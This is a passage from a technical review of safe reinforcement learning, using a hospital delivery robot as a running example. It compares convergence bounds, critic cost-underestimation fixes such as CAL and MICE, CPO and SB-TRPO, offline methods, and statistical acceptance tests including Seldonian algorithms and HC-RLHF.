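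In the online setting, Müller and colleagues were the first to show that an efficient primal-dual method can keep the total positive violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes $K$. Their bound on the total grows as $K^{13/14}$, so the bound on the average per episode falls only as $1/K^{1/14}$, and halving it takes 16,384 times as many episodes. Tran and colleagues note that a bound on the total does not by itself cover the final policy. A bound on the final policy's error follows from the same analysis and also falls as $1/K^{1/14}$, so guaranteeing an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ episodes.

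Tran and colleagues reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Their proof treats the updates and the critic separately. For one cost limit, the distance to the damped solution satisfies

$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\Phi_k+C\eta^2+\eta\,(1+\lambda_{\max})\,\beta_k+\eta H\varepsilon_{\text{act}}.$$

The first two terms are the ones from the exact case. The third contains the critic's error $\beta_k$ in round $k$ and the ceiling $\lambda_{\max}$ on the multiplier, and the last contains the error from fitting the new policy within a restricted class. Any critic can be used in this inequality if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it meets three conditions in every round:

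1. **Optimism.** In every state, the estimated score of an action is at least its immediate score plus the critic's average estimate for the next step. The score combines reward, cost at the current price and the entropy bonus.
2. **Consistency.** The estimated score of the whole policy exceeds its true score by at most $\beta_k$, and its estimated cost is within $\beta_k$ of its true cost.
3. **Boundedness.** The estimated cost of the policy lies between 0 and $H$. The average of $Q^2e^{\eta Q}$ over the policy's actions, where $Q$ is the estimated score, also stays below a known bound, so one update cannot move the policy too far.

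Optimistic estimates understate the cost, so when the algorithm updates $\lambda$, the policy looks safer than it is. The second condition bounds this error by $\beta_k$.

An error made in one round shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ in each later round, but an error that recurs in every round adds about $(1+\lambda_{\max})\beta/\tau$ to the distance. With ten steps, five actions, a slack of 1 and $\tau=0.01$, the ceiling $\lambda_{\max}$ is 52, and a constant error of 0.001 adds about 5. The bound on the violation is then about 100, although costs cannot exceed 10. To bring this part of the bound down to 0.5, the critic would have to be accurate to about $2\times10^{-8}$. The true effect may be far smaller, but the proof guarantees nothing for a critic of ordinary accuracy.

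Much of the gain over Müller and colleagues comes from that ceiling. Their proof allows the damped solution to have $\lambda$ at its maximum, where the formula $V_c-b=\tau\lambda$ no longer holds. Their bound on the violation therefore contains one term proportional to $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ and another proportional to $1/\lambda_{\max}$. Keeping both below $\varepsilon$ requires $\lambda_{\max}\approx1/\varepsilon$ and $\tau\approx\varepsilon^2$. Tran and colleagues show that a fixed ceiling of $2H\log(eA)/\zeta$ always lies above the damped solution's $\lambda$, so $\tau\approx\varepsilon$ is enough. In their analysis, this change alone reduces the number of episodes from $1/\varepsilon^{12}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$. The remaining improvement comes from a tighter analysis of how the errors shrink.

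The fixed ceiling requires a lower bound on the slack $\zeta$ as an input, whereas Müller and colleagues say their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the CMDP. The rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$ also depends on reusing data from earlier policies. If the critic uses only a fresh batch in each round, the proof needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds with $1/\varepsilon^6$ episodes each, or $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ episodes in total.

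For a table of states, $1/\varepsilon^6$ was not new. Tran and colleagues credit Zuo and colleagues with the same exponent earlier in 2026. Their own result extends it to environments described by known features or by more general function classes, without estimating the transition probabilities. The full bound for a table with one limit is

$$\frac{(SA)^3H^{16}}{\zeta^6\varepsilon^6}\ \text{episodes},$$

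up to constants and logarithms. With $SA=100$, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\zeta=1$, this is about $6\times10^{23}$, compared with 400,000 for Liu, Li and Yang's mixture policy under relaxed feasibility. Nobody has shown that a single policy must be so much harder to learn. The lower bound that Tran and colleagues cite grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Damping works much better in their experiment than you would expect from these numbers. They ran their method for 15,000 updates in a small artificial CMDP, with and without the added terms, and measured each policy's true cost afterwards. The damped version swung far less, both with reused data and with fresh batches. They plot single runs because averaging over their 30 random seeds can hide the swings, just as averaging over rounds can.

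The critics in the proofs and the experiment are optimistic because they add an explicit bonus for uncertainty. A neural critic trained in the usual way has no such bonus, and its user doesn't know $\beta_k$. Tran and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

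## Experiments with learned cost estimates

Researchers can measure a neural critic's error in a simulator. They freeze the policy, run it for many episodes, average the discounted cost, and compare the result with the critic's estimate.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares the critic's cost estimates with true cost values for SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a common method for training neural-network policies. The paper treats the average of 100 test episodes as the true value and repeats the test throughout training. On both tasks plotted, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

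The average cost over 100 episodes is itself an estimate. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average is typically off by about 2, so the test can detect a large error in the critic but not a small one.

SAC-Lag is an off-policy method, so it learns from stored transitions, including those from earlier policies. It needs fewer samples than an on-policy method, which uses only data from the current policy. But its critic must estimate the current policy's cost from data that other policies produced, which makes errors more likely.

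### Why the errors tend to be too low

Suppose the robot reaches a junction with three routes, each with a true cost of 0.3 collisions. The critic's estimates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so its errors average to zero. A policy trained to lower the estimated cost takes the first route, whose estimated cost is 0.1 too low.

Each of the critic's training targets includes its estimate for the next step, so the low estimate at one junction also lowers the target at the junction before. Suppose the robot passes ten such junctions in a row, each adding a true cost of 0.3 and the same three errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, the true discounted cost from the first junction is 2.87, but the estimate is 1.91. If the limit is 2.5, the policy exceeds it while $\lambda$ falls.

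New data correct some of these errors. When the robot takes the first route and averages 0.3 collisions, the critic raises its estimate, and the policy switches to the route that now has the lowest estimated cost, which the critic is probably underestimating too. Overestimates are corrected less because the policy avoids those routes, but they reduce reward rather than cause collisions.

The effect should be strongest when $\lambda$ is high, so the critic may be least reliable when reducing the policy's cost matters most.

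On-policy methods underestimate costs too. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts $\lambda$ using the current violation, its running total and its rate of change. Taking averages over 1,000 episodes as the true values, it found that both methods' critics consistently underestimated the cost across the environments tested.

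Gao and colleagues attribute this to the same selection effect, but it may not be the only cause. These critics learn from costs observed under the current policy, without explicitly searching for the lowest-cost action. A network whose estimates start near zero will also underestimate large costs until it has learned them. Wu and colleagues report a similar difficulty on PointButton2, a navigation task with rare costs, where even a deliberately raised estimate did not exceed the measured cost early in training. The measurements in the two papers do not show how much of the underestimation comes from slow learning and how much from selection.

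### Raising the estimate when critics disagree

To counter the bias, Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. They then replace the single estimate with

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean of the critics' estimates}+k\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. On the two tasks where SAC-Lag had failed, setting $k=2$ generally kept the estimate above the measured cost, and the policies stayed within the limit more reliably.

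No theorem guarantees that this estimate is an upper bound. Suppose four critics estimate a route's cost at 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 collisions. With $k=2$, the raised estimate is about 0.27, which is still too low if the true cost is 0.30. The standard deviation measures disagreement, and critics trained on the same data can produce similar wrong estimates. If none of them can represent the true cost, more data won't reveal the error. The uncertainty bonus in *DOPE*, by contrast, is provably at least as large as the estimation error with high probability, but only when the states can be listed in a table.

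Raising the cost estimate also sacrifices reward, as a safety margin does. Wu and colleagues therefore combine it with an augmented Lagrangian, the quadratic penalty that Lu and colleagues use to stop policies from oscillating. In the policy update, their method, CAL, replaces $\lambda$ with

$$\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(\hat V_c^{\text{UCB}}-b)\big\},$$

where $\hat V_c^{\text{UCB}}$ is the average raised estimate and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=10$, an estimate 0.2 over the limit immediately triples the weight on cost, and an estimate 0.2 under the limit reduces it to zero. The policy therefore changes less from round to round and collects more data about similar situations. The critics then disagree less, so the added caution shrinks.

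Wu and colleagues tested CAL on navigation tasks from the Safety-Gym benchmark and on simulated walking and running robots with speed limits, using six random seeds. CAL used $k=0.5$ on every task but one, and it outperformed the other off-policy methods when data were scarce. Setting $k=0$, which stops CAL from raising its cost estimate, caused many more violations, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the policy never settled within the limit. This is good evidence that raising the estimate matters, because nothing else in the method changed.

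CAL may also have had an advantage over its competitors because it made more updates per environment step, usually 20. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the other off-policy methods more updates on two tasks. Those methods then earned higher rewards but did not satisfy the limit any better.

CAL's pseudocode updates $\lambda$ using the average estimated cost of stored state-action pairs, many of which come from older policies. The cost value $V_c$ in the theorems is instead an average over trajectories that start from the task's starting states and follow the current policy. These two averages can differ even with a perfect critic, so a guarantee about one does not automatically apply to the other.

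Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The policy set bids and could change only once a week, and the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the last two of the four weeks, CAL had the lowest violation rates, at 18.2% and 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them.

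### Adding cost near earlier violations

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, raises the estimated cost only near states where something has already gone wrong. It stores the unsafe states from the latest round of data and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours among them. If $\ell_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, the added cost, which they call intrinsic cost, is

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2+0.001}}.$$

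Before rescaling, this value is 3.2 for a state identical to ten stored ones, about 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The critic then learns from the ordinary cost plus $w\,c^I$, where $w$ is an adjustable weight. The algorithm compares the critic's estimates with costs from sampled runs, then raises $w$ if the estimates are too low and lowers it if they are too high.

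Gao and colleagues ran MICE for ten million steps on each of eight main tasks, four in navigation and four in locomotion, with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. It had fewer violations than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In locomotion, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The gap between its estimates and the measured costs shrank towards zero.

An ablation suggests that it matters where the algorithm adds the cost. When Gao and colleagues replaced $c^I$ with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the policies earned less. A constant of 5 also led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a higher estimate was not always safer. This is plausible, because adding the same amount everywhere does not help distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. In another test, they tried a simpler correction, using the larger of two critics' estimates, which reduced the underestimation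 but did not remove it.

MICE has a convergence theorem, but its assumptions rule out the neural networks used in the experiments. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a critic that stores a separate value for each state-action pair, and an agent that tries every pair, including the dangerous ones, infinitely often.

The proof also relies on the added cost shrinking to zero. The formula for $w$ multiplies the correction by $\gamma^n$ at update $n$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.00004 at the thousandth, whether or not the critic still underestimates the cost. Under the theorem, the critic then converges to the optimal cost values. Gao and colleagues interpret this as convergence to the optimal solution, but the theorem covers only the critic, not the policy.

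### Constrained Policy Optimization in theory and in code

Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017 with a bound on how far any single update can exceed the cost limit. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose predicted cost is at most $b$ and whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most a small number $\varphi$. The limit on divergence defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the prediction to be useful.

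The prediction starts from the true cost of the current policy and adds the new policy's cost advantages. It weights these advantages by how often the current policy visits each state, because nobody has run the new policy yet. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, and the trust region limits this difference. As Gao and colleagues restate the result, the true cost after an update satisfies

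$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and then the old one. The bound does not accumulate over updates, because each prediction starts from the current policy's true cost.

Gao and colleagues use $\varphi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, which makes the allowed excess $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is only 0.02, a policy with a limit of 25 may exceed it by up to 28. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, and the bound for this policy is above 100 once $\epsilon_c$ is above 0.054.

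The code solves an easier problem than the one in the theorem. The CPO-based version of MICE, which keeps CPO's update apart from the added cost, makes these approximations:

- It replaces the reward and cost predictions with straight-line approximations around the current parameters.
- It replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a quadratic approximation.
- It estimates the current policy's cost and the advantages from sampled runs and learned critics.
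- If the policy exceeds the limit, it ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost.

The bound covers none of these changes. Errors in the advantages are especially harmful because the prediction multiplies the average advantage by $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, cost advantages that are 0.01 too low on average make the predicted total cost 1 too low. The theorem also assumes that the update finds a policy that meets the limit, so it doesn't apply when the trust region contains no such policy.

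For MICE, Gao and colleagues subtract the expected total of the added cost, $w\,c^I$, from the right-hand side of the bound. The subtracted term works like a safety margin, but it disappears as $w$ goes to zero.

### SB-TRPO and the cost of recovery steps

CPO's recovery step can also leave the policy with little reward. Suppose the robot earns its reward only by entering the lobby, where it can drive either safely or dangerously. At first, it enters the lobby in 10% of shifts and sometimes drives dangerously there. The best policy always enters and always drives safely. But avoiding the lobby also reduces cost, and while some dangerous driving remains, more visits would add cost, so CPO does not increase them. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove in *SB-TRPO* that, in a two-state version of this problem, CPO's share of the best possible reward never exceeds its initial share, here 10%.

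Their own method is for problems in which no cost is acceptable, so the cost limit is zero. Each update finds the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, then chooses the highest-reward policy in that region that achieves at least a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction. With $\beta=0.75$, if the largest possible reduction is 2, the update must reduce the cost by at least 1.5. Setting $\beta=1$ gives CPO.

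For a finite environment, Wagner and colleagues prove that this ideal update eventually reduces the cost to its lowest possible value. If $\beta<1$, the reward also converges to the best that any lowest-cost policy can earn. The result holds for the last policy, not just an average, and from any starting policy. However, each update requires the exact reward and cost of every nearby policy and an exact solution to the resulting optimisation problem. The theorem also gives no rate, so we cannot tell from it how many updates or samples are enough.

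The practical version estimates the reward and cost gradients from sampled runs. It computes one step that raises reward as fast as possible and another that lowers cost as fast as possible, then takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. To reduce cost by 1.5, the average must give the cost step a weight of 5/6, since $\frac16\times1-\frac56\times2=-1.5$.

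Wagner and colleagues prove much less for this version. With exact gradients, a small enough step lowers the cost unless the cost gradient is zero. The reward does not fall if the cost step has no component opposite the reward gradient. Neither result shows that the policy reaches zero cost.

They compared it with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later version of Safety-Gym, using five seeds and 20 million steps per run. Every method had a cost limit of zero. For three of the methods, the table gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward. PPO-Lagrangian is a widely used primal-dual method.

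| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 8.7 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.43 | 77%, −1.6 | 59%, −0.47 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.53 | 93%, −1.4 | 65%, −0.2 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 2.4 | 86%, −1.5 | 47%, 2.8 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 2.1 | 82%, −0.89 | 45%, 2.6 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 890 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 49 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 40 |

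On the Push and Goal tasks, CPO earned negative rewards, while SB-TRPO made progress but was often less safe. On Car Goal, a third of SB-TRPO's episodes had a violation, and its average cost was 18. The same policy could count as safe under the usual benchmark limit, which is an average cost of 25.

For these results, Wagner and colleagues calculated the advantages directly from the observed rewards and costs instead of using a learned critic, which avoids the errors that critics pass from one step to the next. A version with a critic gave similar results once they raised $\beta$ to 0.8. Critic bias therefore cannot explain all the violations. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare costs and noisy gradients explain part of the rest, and recommend additional safeguards when a policy is deployed.

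A limit of zero also puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage because costs are never negative, so $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. If a zero-cost policy exists, the slack $\zeta$ is zero, and strict-feasibility bounds that contain $1/\zeta^2$ no longer apply. Wagner and colleagues also ran the other methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

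### Critic errors when learning from a log

A policy trained on a fixed log cannot collect new data to correct the critic. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies how the training method affects the policy's sensitivity to critic errors.

A common method, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated advantages. Each action's weight is $\exp(\hat A/\tau)$, where $\hat A$ is its estimated advantage and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. If the critic overestimates an action's advantage by $3\tau$, that action gets about 20 times the weight it should.

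Keswani and colleagues derive the effect for normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average weight is too large by a factor of $\exp(\sigma^2/2\tau^2)$, and the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean is $\exp(\sigma^2/\tau^2)-1$. When $\sigma$ rises from $\tau$ to $3\tau$, the factor grows from 1.6 to 90 and the relative variance from 1.7 to 8,100.

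Their method, FOCAL, instead moves each action a short distance in the direction the critic predicts will improve it, while keeping it close to the logged action. The bound on the variance of this update is proportional to the variance of the critic's error, so tripling $\sigma$ multiplies the bound by nine. The comparison overstates the practical difference because real implementations of advantage-weighted regression cap the weights. The cap prevents extreme weights, but all actions that reach it then count equally.

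FOCAL uses a hazard critic, which predicts the worst future violation, to decide whether a state is safe. It trains the policy to increase reward in states classified as safe and to reduce future violations in the others. The theorem takes this classification as given, but as with CRPO, a small error near the threshold can train the policy on the wrong objective.

Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's update with capped advantage-weighted regression on two tasks, using three training runs each. Costs stayed below the limit with FOCAL's own update, but with the replacement they varied more and exceeded the limit several times during training. This agrees with the theory but does not test it directly, because the experiment did not vary the size of the critic's error.

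FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 simulated tasks, but an individual run can exceed the limit even when the average does not. On CarGoal2, the mean over three runs was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, one of the three runs must have averaged about 1.9 times the limit.

### Seeds, settings and step budgets

The simulated experiments use between three and six training runs per task. If a method produces an unsafe policy in 20% of runs on average, three runs would all be safe 51% of the time, and six would all be safe 26% of the time. The theorems bound the probability of such a failure by $\delta$, which is often set to 0.05 or less. Three to six runs are too few to show whether a method meets that bound.

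Choosing the settings also takes data. Wu and colleagues set the strength of CAL's quadratic penalty to 10 on most tasks, 100 on one and 1,000 on two others, but left most competing methods at their default settings. Wagner and colleagues used the same $\beta$ throughout, so their comparison depends less on tuning, but they also ran the competing methods mostly at default settings. The step counts in such papers cover only the final training runs. They exclude the runs needed to find good settings, any of which could also cause collisions in a hospital.

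The simulators also make it easier to train the critic because they report every cost exactly, while a real robot's sensors might miss a light collision or record one that never happened. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noisy costs could introduce errors into MICE's memory of unsafe states. They suggest storing states with a high expected future cost instead, but that also depends on an estimate. They note that collecting unsafe examples can be prohibitively expensive in areas such as autonomous driving, and propose using existing logs there.

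We cannot use the number of training steps to confirm or refute the worst-case bounds. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, Mondal and Aggarwal's bound for policy-gradient methods is $10^{14}$ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms, while MICE succeeded after $10^7$. This doesn't contradict the bound, which also has to cover much harder problems than these benchmarks. For the same reason, success on a benchmark after $10^7$ steps does not show that the same number would be enough for the hospital's robot.

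## Tests of a finished policy

A hospital can test a trained robot without trusting the algorithm that produced it. It can freeze the policy, run it for a number of new shifts, count the collisions and compare the average per shift with the limit. The test is valid even if training didn't converge or the critic underestimated collisions. It also works for a mixture policy, as long as the hospital draws from the mixture in the test exactly as it will in use.

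### How many episodes a test needs

The average over $N$ test episodes, $\bar C$, may be lower than the true expected cost by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely this is. If the episodes are independent and each has a total cost between 0 and $B$, the probability that $\bar C$ falls at least $m$ below the true value is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2Nm^2}{B^2}\Big).$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

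$$N=\frac{B^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}.$$

The hospital accepts the policy only if $\bar C+m\le b$. A policy over the limit then passes with probability at most $\delta$. With costs between 0 and 10 and $\delta=0.05$, a margin of 0.5 requires about 600 episodes, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 60,000. The 600-episode test cannot be used for a limit of 0.3 collisions, because even a robot that never hit anything would fail it.

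A test also rejects some safe policies. The best permitted policy averages exactly 0.3 collisions, which is the limit, so it fails at least 95% of the time. The inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing only if the true average is at least $2m$ below the limit. With $m=0.05$, the average can be at most 0.2 collisions, so the robot can take the lobby in only a quarter of its shifts and delivers 7 parcels instead of 8.

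Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread, in which half of all shifts have no collisions and half have ten. Real shifts probably vary much less. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, suggest Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound as a tighter alternative. It uses the variance $s^2$ measured in the test. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

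$$V_c\le\bar C+\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

If collisions are independent and average 0.3 per shift, their variance is also about 0.3, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 3,500 shifts instead of 60,000. Half of that margin comes from the last term, which allows for shifts with many collisions that are too rare to have appeared in the sample.

Student's t-test drops that term and treats the average as normally distributed. It needs only about 325 shifts for the same margin, but it can fail badly when the cost comes from rare events. Suppose a robot has ten collisions in one shift out of 30 and none in the others. Its average of 0.33 collisions per shift is over the limit, but a test of 50 shifts has an 18% chance of including no collisions. The t-test then gives an upper bound of zero and the robot passes, although the test should pass an unsafe policy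 at most 5% of the time.

### Why the size of the problem drops out

Neither formula contains the number of states $S$ or actions $A$, because the test estimates a single average and only the states the policy visits affect it. If the robot never enters the east wing, the hospital needs no data from there. A margin of 0.5 takes 600 episodes whether the robot has 20 states or 100,000. In the earlier example with 100 state-action pairs, learning a policy to the same accuracy by acting took 400,000 episodes, even before including constant factors.

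But the hospital learns much less from a test. Passing doesn't show that the policy earns close to the best possible reward, and if the policy fails, the test doesn't identify one that would pass.

The range $B$ still matters. If an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of up to 1, a margin of 0.5 requires six million episodes. If the margin grows in proportion to the range, the number of episodes stays at 600.

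### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose training produces 20 candidates, all slightly over the limit, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes, and that the hospital therefore installs a policy over the limit, can be as high as 64%. The results are usually not independent when all the tests use the same log or the same simulated shifts. Adding the 20 probabilities still gives a valid upper bound, but here that bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

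The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each test allows a failure probability of 0.25%, and the probabilities again add up to at most 5%. The number of episodes grows slowly with the number of candidates because $N$ depends on $\delta$ only through the logarithm of $1/\delta$. For a margin of 0.5, it doubles to 1,200 with 20 candidates and is about 2,000 with 1,000 candidates.

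For this correction, the hospital has to fix the list of candidates before it sees the test data. A training algorithm that keeps adjusting a neural network to lower its measured cost has no such list. The hospital can instead hold out some data, train on the rest, and use the held-out data once, to test the policy that training chose. That policy doesn't depend on the held-out data, so the ordinary bound applies.

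The held-out set loses this property if the policy fails and the engineers adjust it and retest it on the same data. A hospital that expects to need several attempts can use fresh shifts for each and halve the allowed failure probability each time, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth test then takes a little over three times as many episodes as a single test at 5%.

### Algorithms that may refuse to answer

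Thomas and colleagues build the test into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $a$ returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. For a cost limit, $g(\pi)=V_c^\pi-b$. The usual design has three steps:

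1. Split the data into two sets.
2. Use the first set to choose one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second set to calculate an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Since the algorithm takes the test into account when choosing a candidate, it can give up some reward to improve the candidate's chance of passing. If the algorithm refuses to return a policy, the hospital keeps its existing controller. An earlier paper on the approach, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), notes that an algorithm that always refuses is also Seldonian. Users should therefore ask how often an algorithm returns a policy, as well as how often it returns an unsafe one.

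The guarantee limits the chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, but it doesn't promise that 95% of the policies it returns are safe. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) makes this point about a similar certificate. Suppose only one training run in 100 produces a safe candidate, safe candidates always pass, and unsafe ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 safe policies and 495 unsafe ones pass, so 83% of the policies that pass are unsafe. Even when the test is valid, passing it is much weaker evidence of safety if training rarely produces safe policies.

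### The experiments of Thomas and colleagues

Two of the experiments used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points with about 95% probability. In a related task, Thomas and colleagues required a classifier to meet five definitions of fairness, one at a time, and ran 250 trials for each amount of data. Only the Seldonian methods reliably met all five, though with little data they were sometimes less accurate or returned no solution.

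The experiment closest to a CMDP concerned insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a formula with two adjustable settings calculates the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it dangerously. Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The algorithm could change the settings only if it was confident, with $\delta=0.05$, that low blood sugar would not become more common.

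The algorithm had 27 candidates, each a range of settings covering a quarter of the range a physician might allow. The list was short enough that the algorithm needed no held-out set and tested all 27 on the same data. It divided $\delta$ by 28 because it also had to bound the current treatment's cost.

The data came from days on which the simulated patient used settings drawn at random from the whole range. For each candidate, the algorithm used the days whose settings fell inside the candidate's range, about 15 out of 60. It reduced the noise further with a model of a similar but not identical patient.

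In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data, and always did with about six months. A version without the safety constraint often made low blood sugar worse when data were scarce. Its treatments were safe in at least 95% of trials after about 75 days, roughly when the constrained version began returning solutions frequently. The safety guarantee therefore required little extra data in this case.

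Seeing no failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the failure rate for this simulated patient is below the promised 5%, since even a true rate of 1.5% would give that result only about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the other nine simulated adults, who had 32 trials each. The tests also used Student's t-test, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian". In their earlier work, fully valid bounds had often needed too much data.

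### Testing a new policy on old data

The diabetes experiment tested treatments without first applying them to the patient. Such off-policy testing usually relies on importance sampling, the same reweighting by likelihood that lets Tian and colleagues reuse older rollouts. For a policy that makes many decisions, the weight is the product of one probability ratio per step. If the new robot policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten actions logged in a shift, that shift gets a weight of 1,024.

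Weighted costs can then range from 0 to about 10,000 instead of 0 to 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.5 requires around 600 million logged shifts instead of 600 fresh ones. Thomas and colleagues avoid the product by changing the settings only once a day. Other methods keep the new policy close to the old one, which keeps the weights small but also limits the improvement.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) combines that restriction with a data split. Its Safe OPG method trains a policy on one part of a log and uses the other part to check that performance exceeds a set threshold with high probability. If the policy fails, the method increases the penalty for departing from the old policy. Each further check on the same data makes it more likely that a bad policy will pass, so a strict guarantee would need to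 correct for the number of checks.

Haroon and Fleming test the log itself. Their method ranks logged episodes by how safe they look, selects the safest, and trains a policy to imitate them. A person judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes is within the cost budget. The method uses these judgments to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe. If the judgments don't support that claim, it issues no certificate. It issued certificates on four of 15 simulated tasks. The average cost of the trained policies was within budget on all four, and on eight of the 11 tasks without a certificate. The certificate covers only the training data, so the policy still has to be tested separately, because it can make mistakes that appear in none of the episodes it imitates.

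### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. An episode is one prompt and one response, and the cost is a harmfulness score from a second model trained on human judgments. During training, the method, HC-RLHF, adds a multiple of the score's standard deviation to its average, which makes the model more likely to pass the later test on held-out prompts.

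In 30 runs of the method on a small model with $\delta=0.1$, every returned model was safe by the harmfulness score. The failure rate is therefore below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment shows that training produced safe candidates, not how well the test catches unsafe ones.

A second experiment used 4,000 held-out samples for the safety test and tried five limits on the average score. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, exceeded the two strictest. With one run per limit, this is only weak evidence that the extra caution helps.

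### Acceptance tests for a policy from a vendor

A buyer may receive a policy as a sealed program that takes observations and returns actions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this case. An episode counts as a failure if the policy exceeds the cost budget or doesn't complete the task. Without the second condition, a robot that never left its depot would pass.

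They then calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate, which is exact for independent pass-or-fail results. If $N$ episodes produce no failures, the bound is

$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

At 95% confidence, 59 episodes without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%. This takes far fewer episodes than estimating expected cost to within 0.05 collisions, but it doesn't bound the expected cost. A policy can exceed its budget in fewer than 5% of episodes and still have a high average cost if those episodes have very high costs.

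GS and colleagues repeat the test with errors added to the robot's sensors and movements. The error levels at which the policy passes make up its operational design domain, the conditions in which the buyer may use it. If the buyer tests 100 combinations of errors, the domain as a whole needs the same correction for multiple tests as a list of 100 candidates. In simulated control tasks, the procedure rejected policies that did not comply and found the conditions in which safety-trained policies passed.

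### Collecting test data safely

Fresh test episodes can cause real collisions. If the hospital tests an unsafe policy that averages 0.5 collisions per shift for 600 shifts, about 300 collisions will occur before the policy fails the test.

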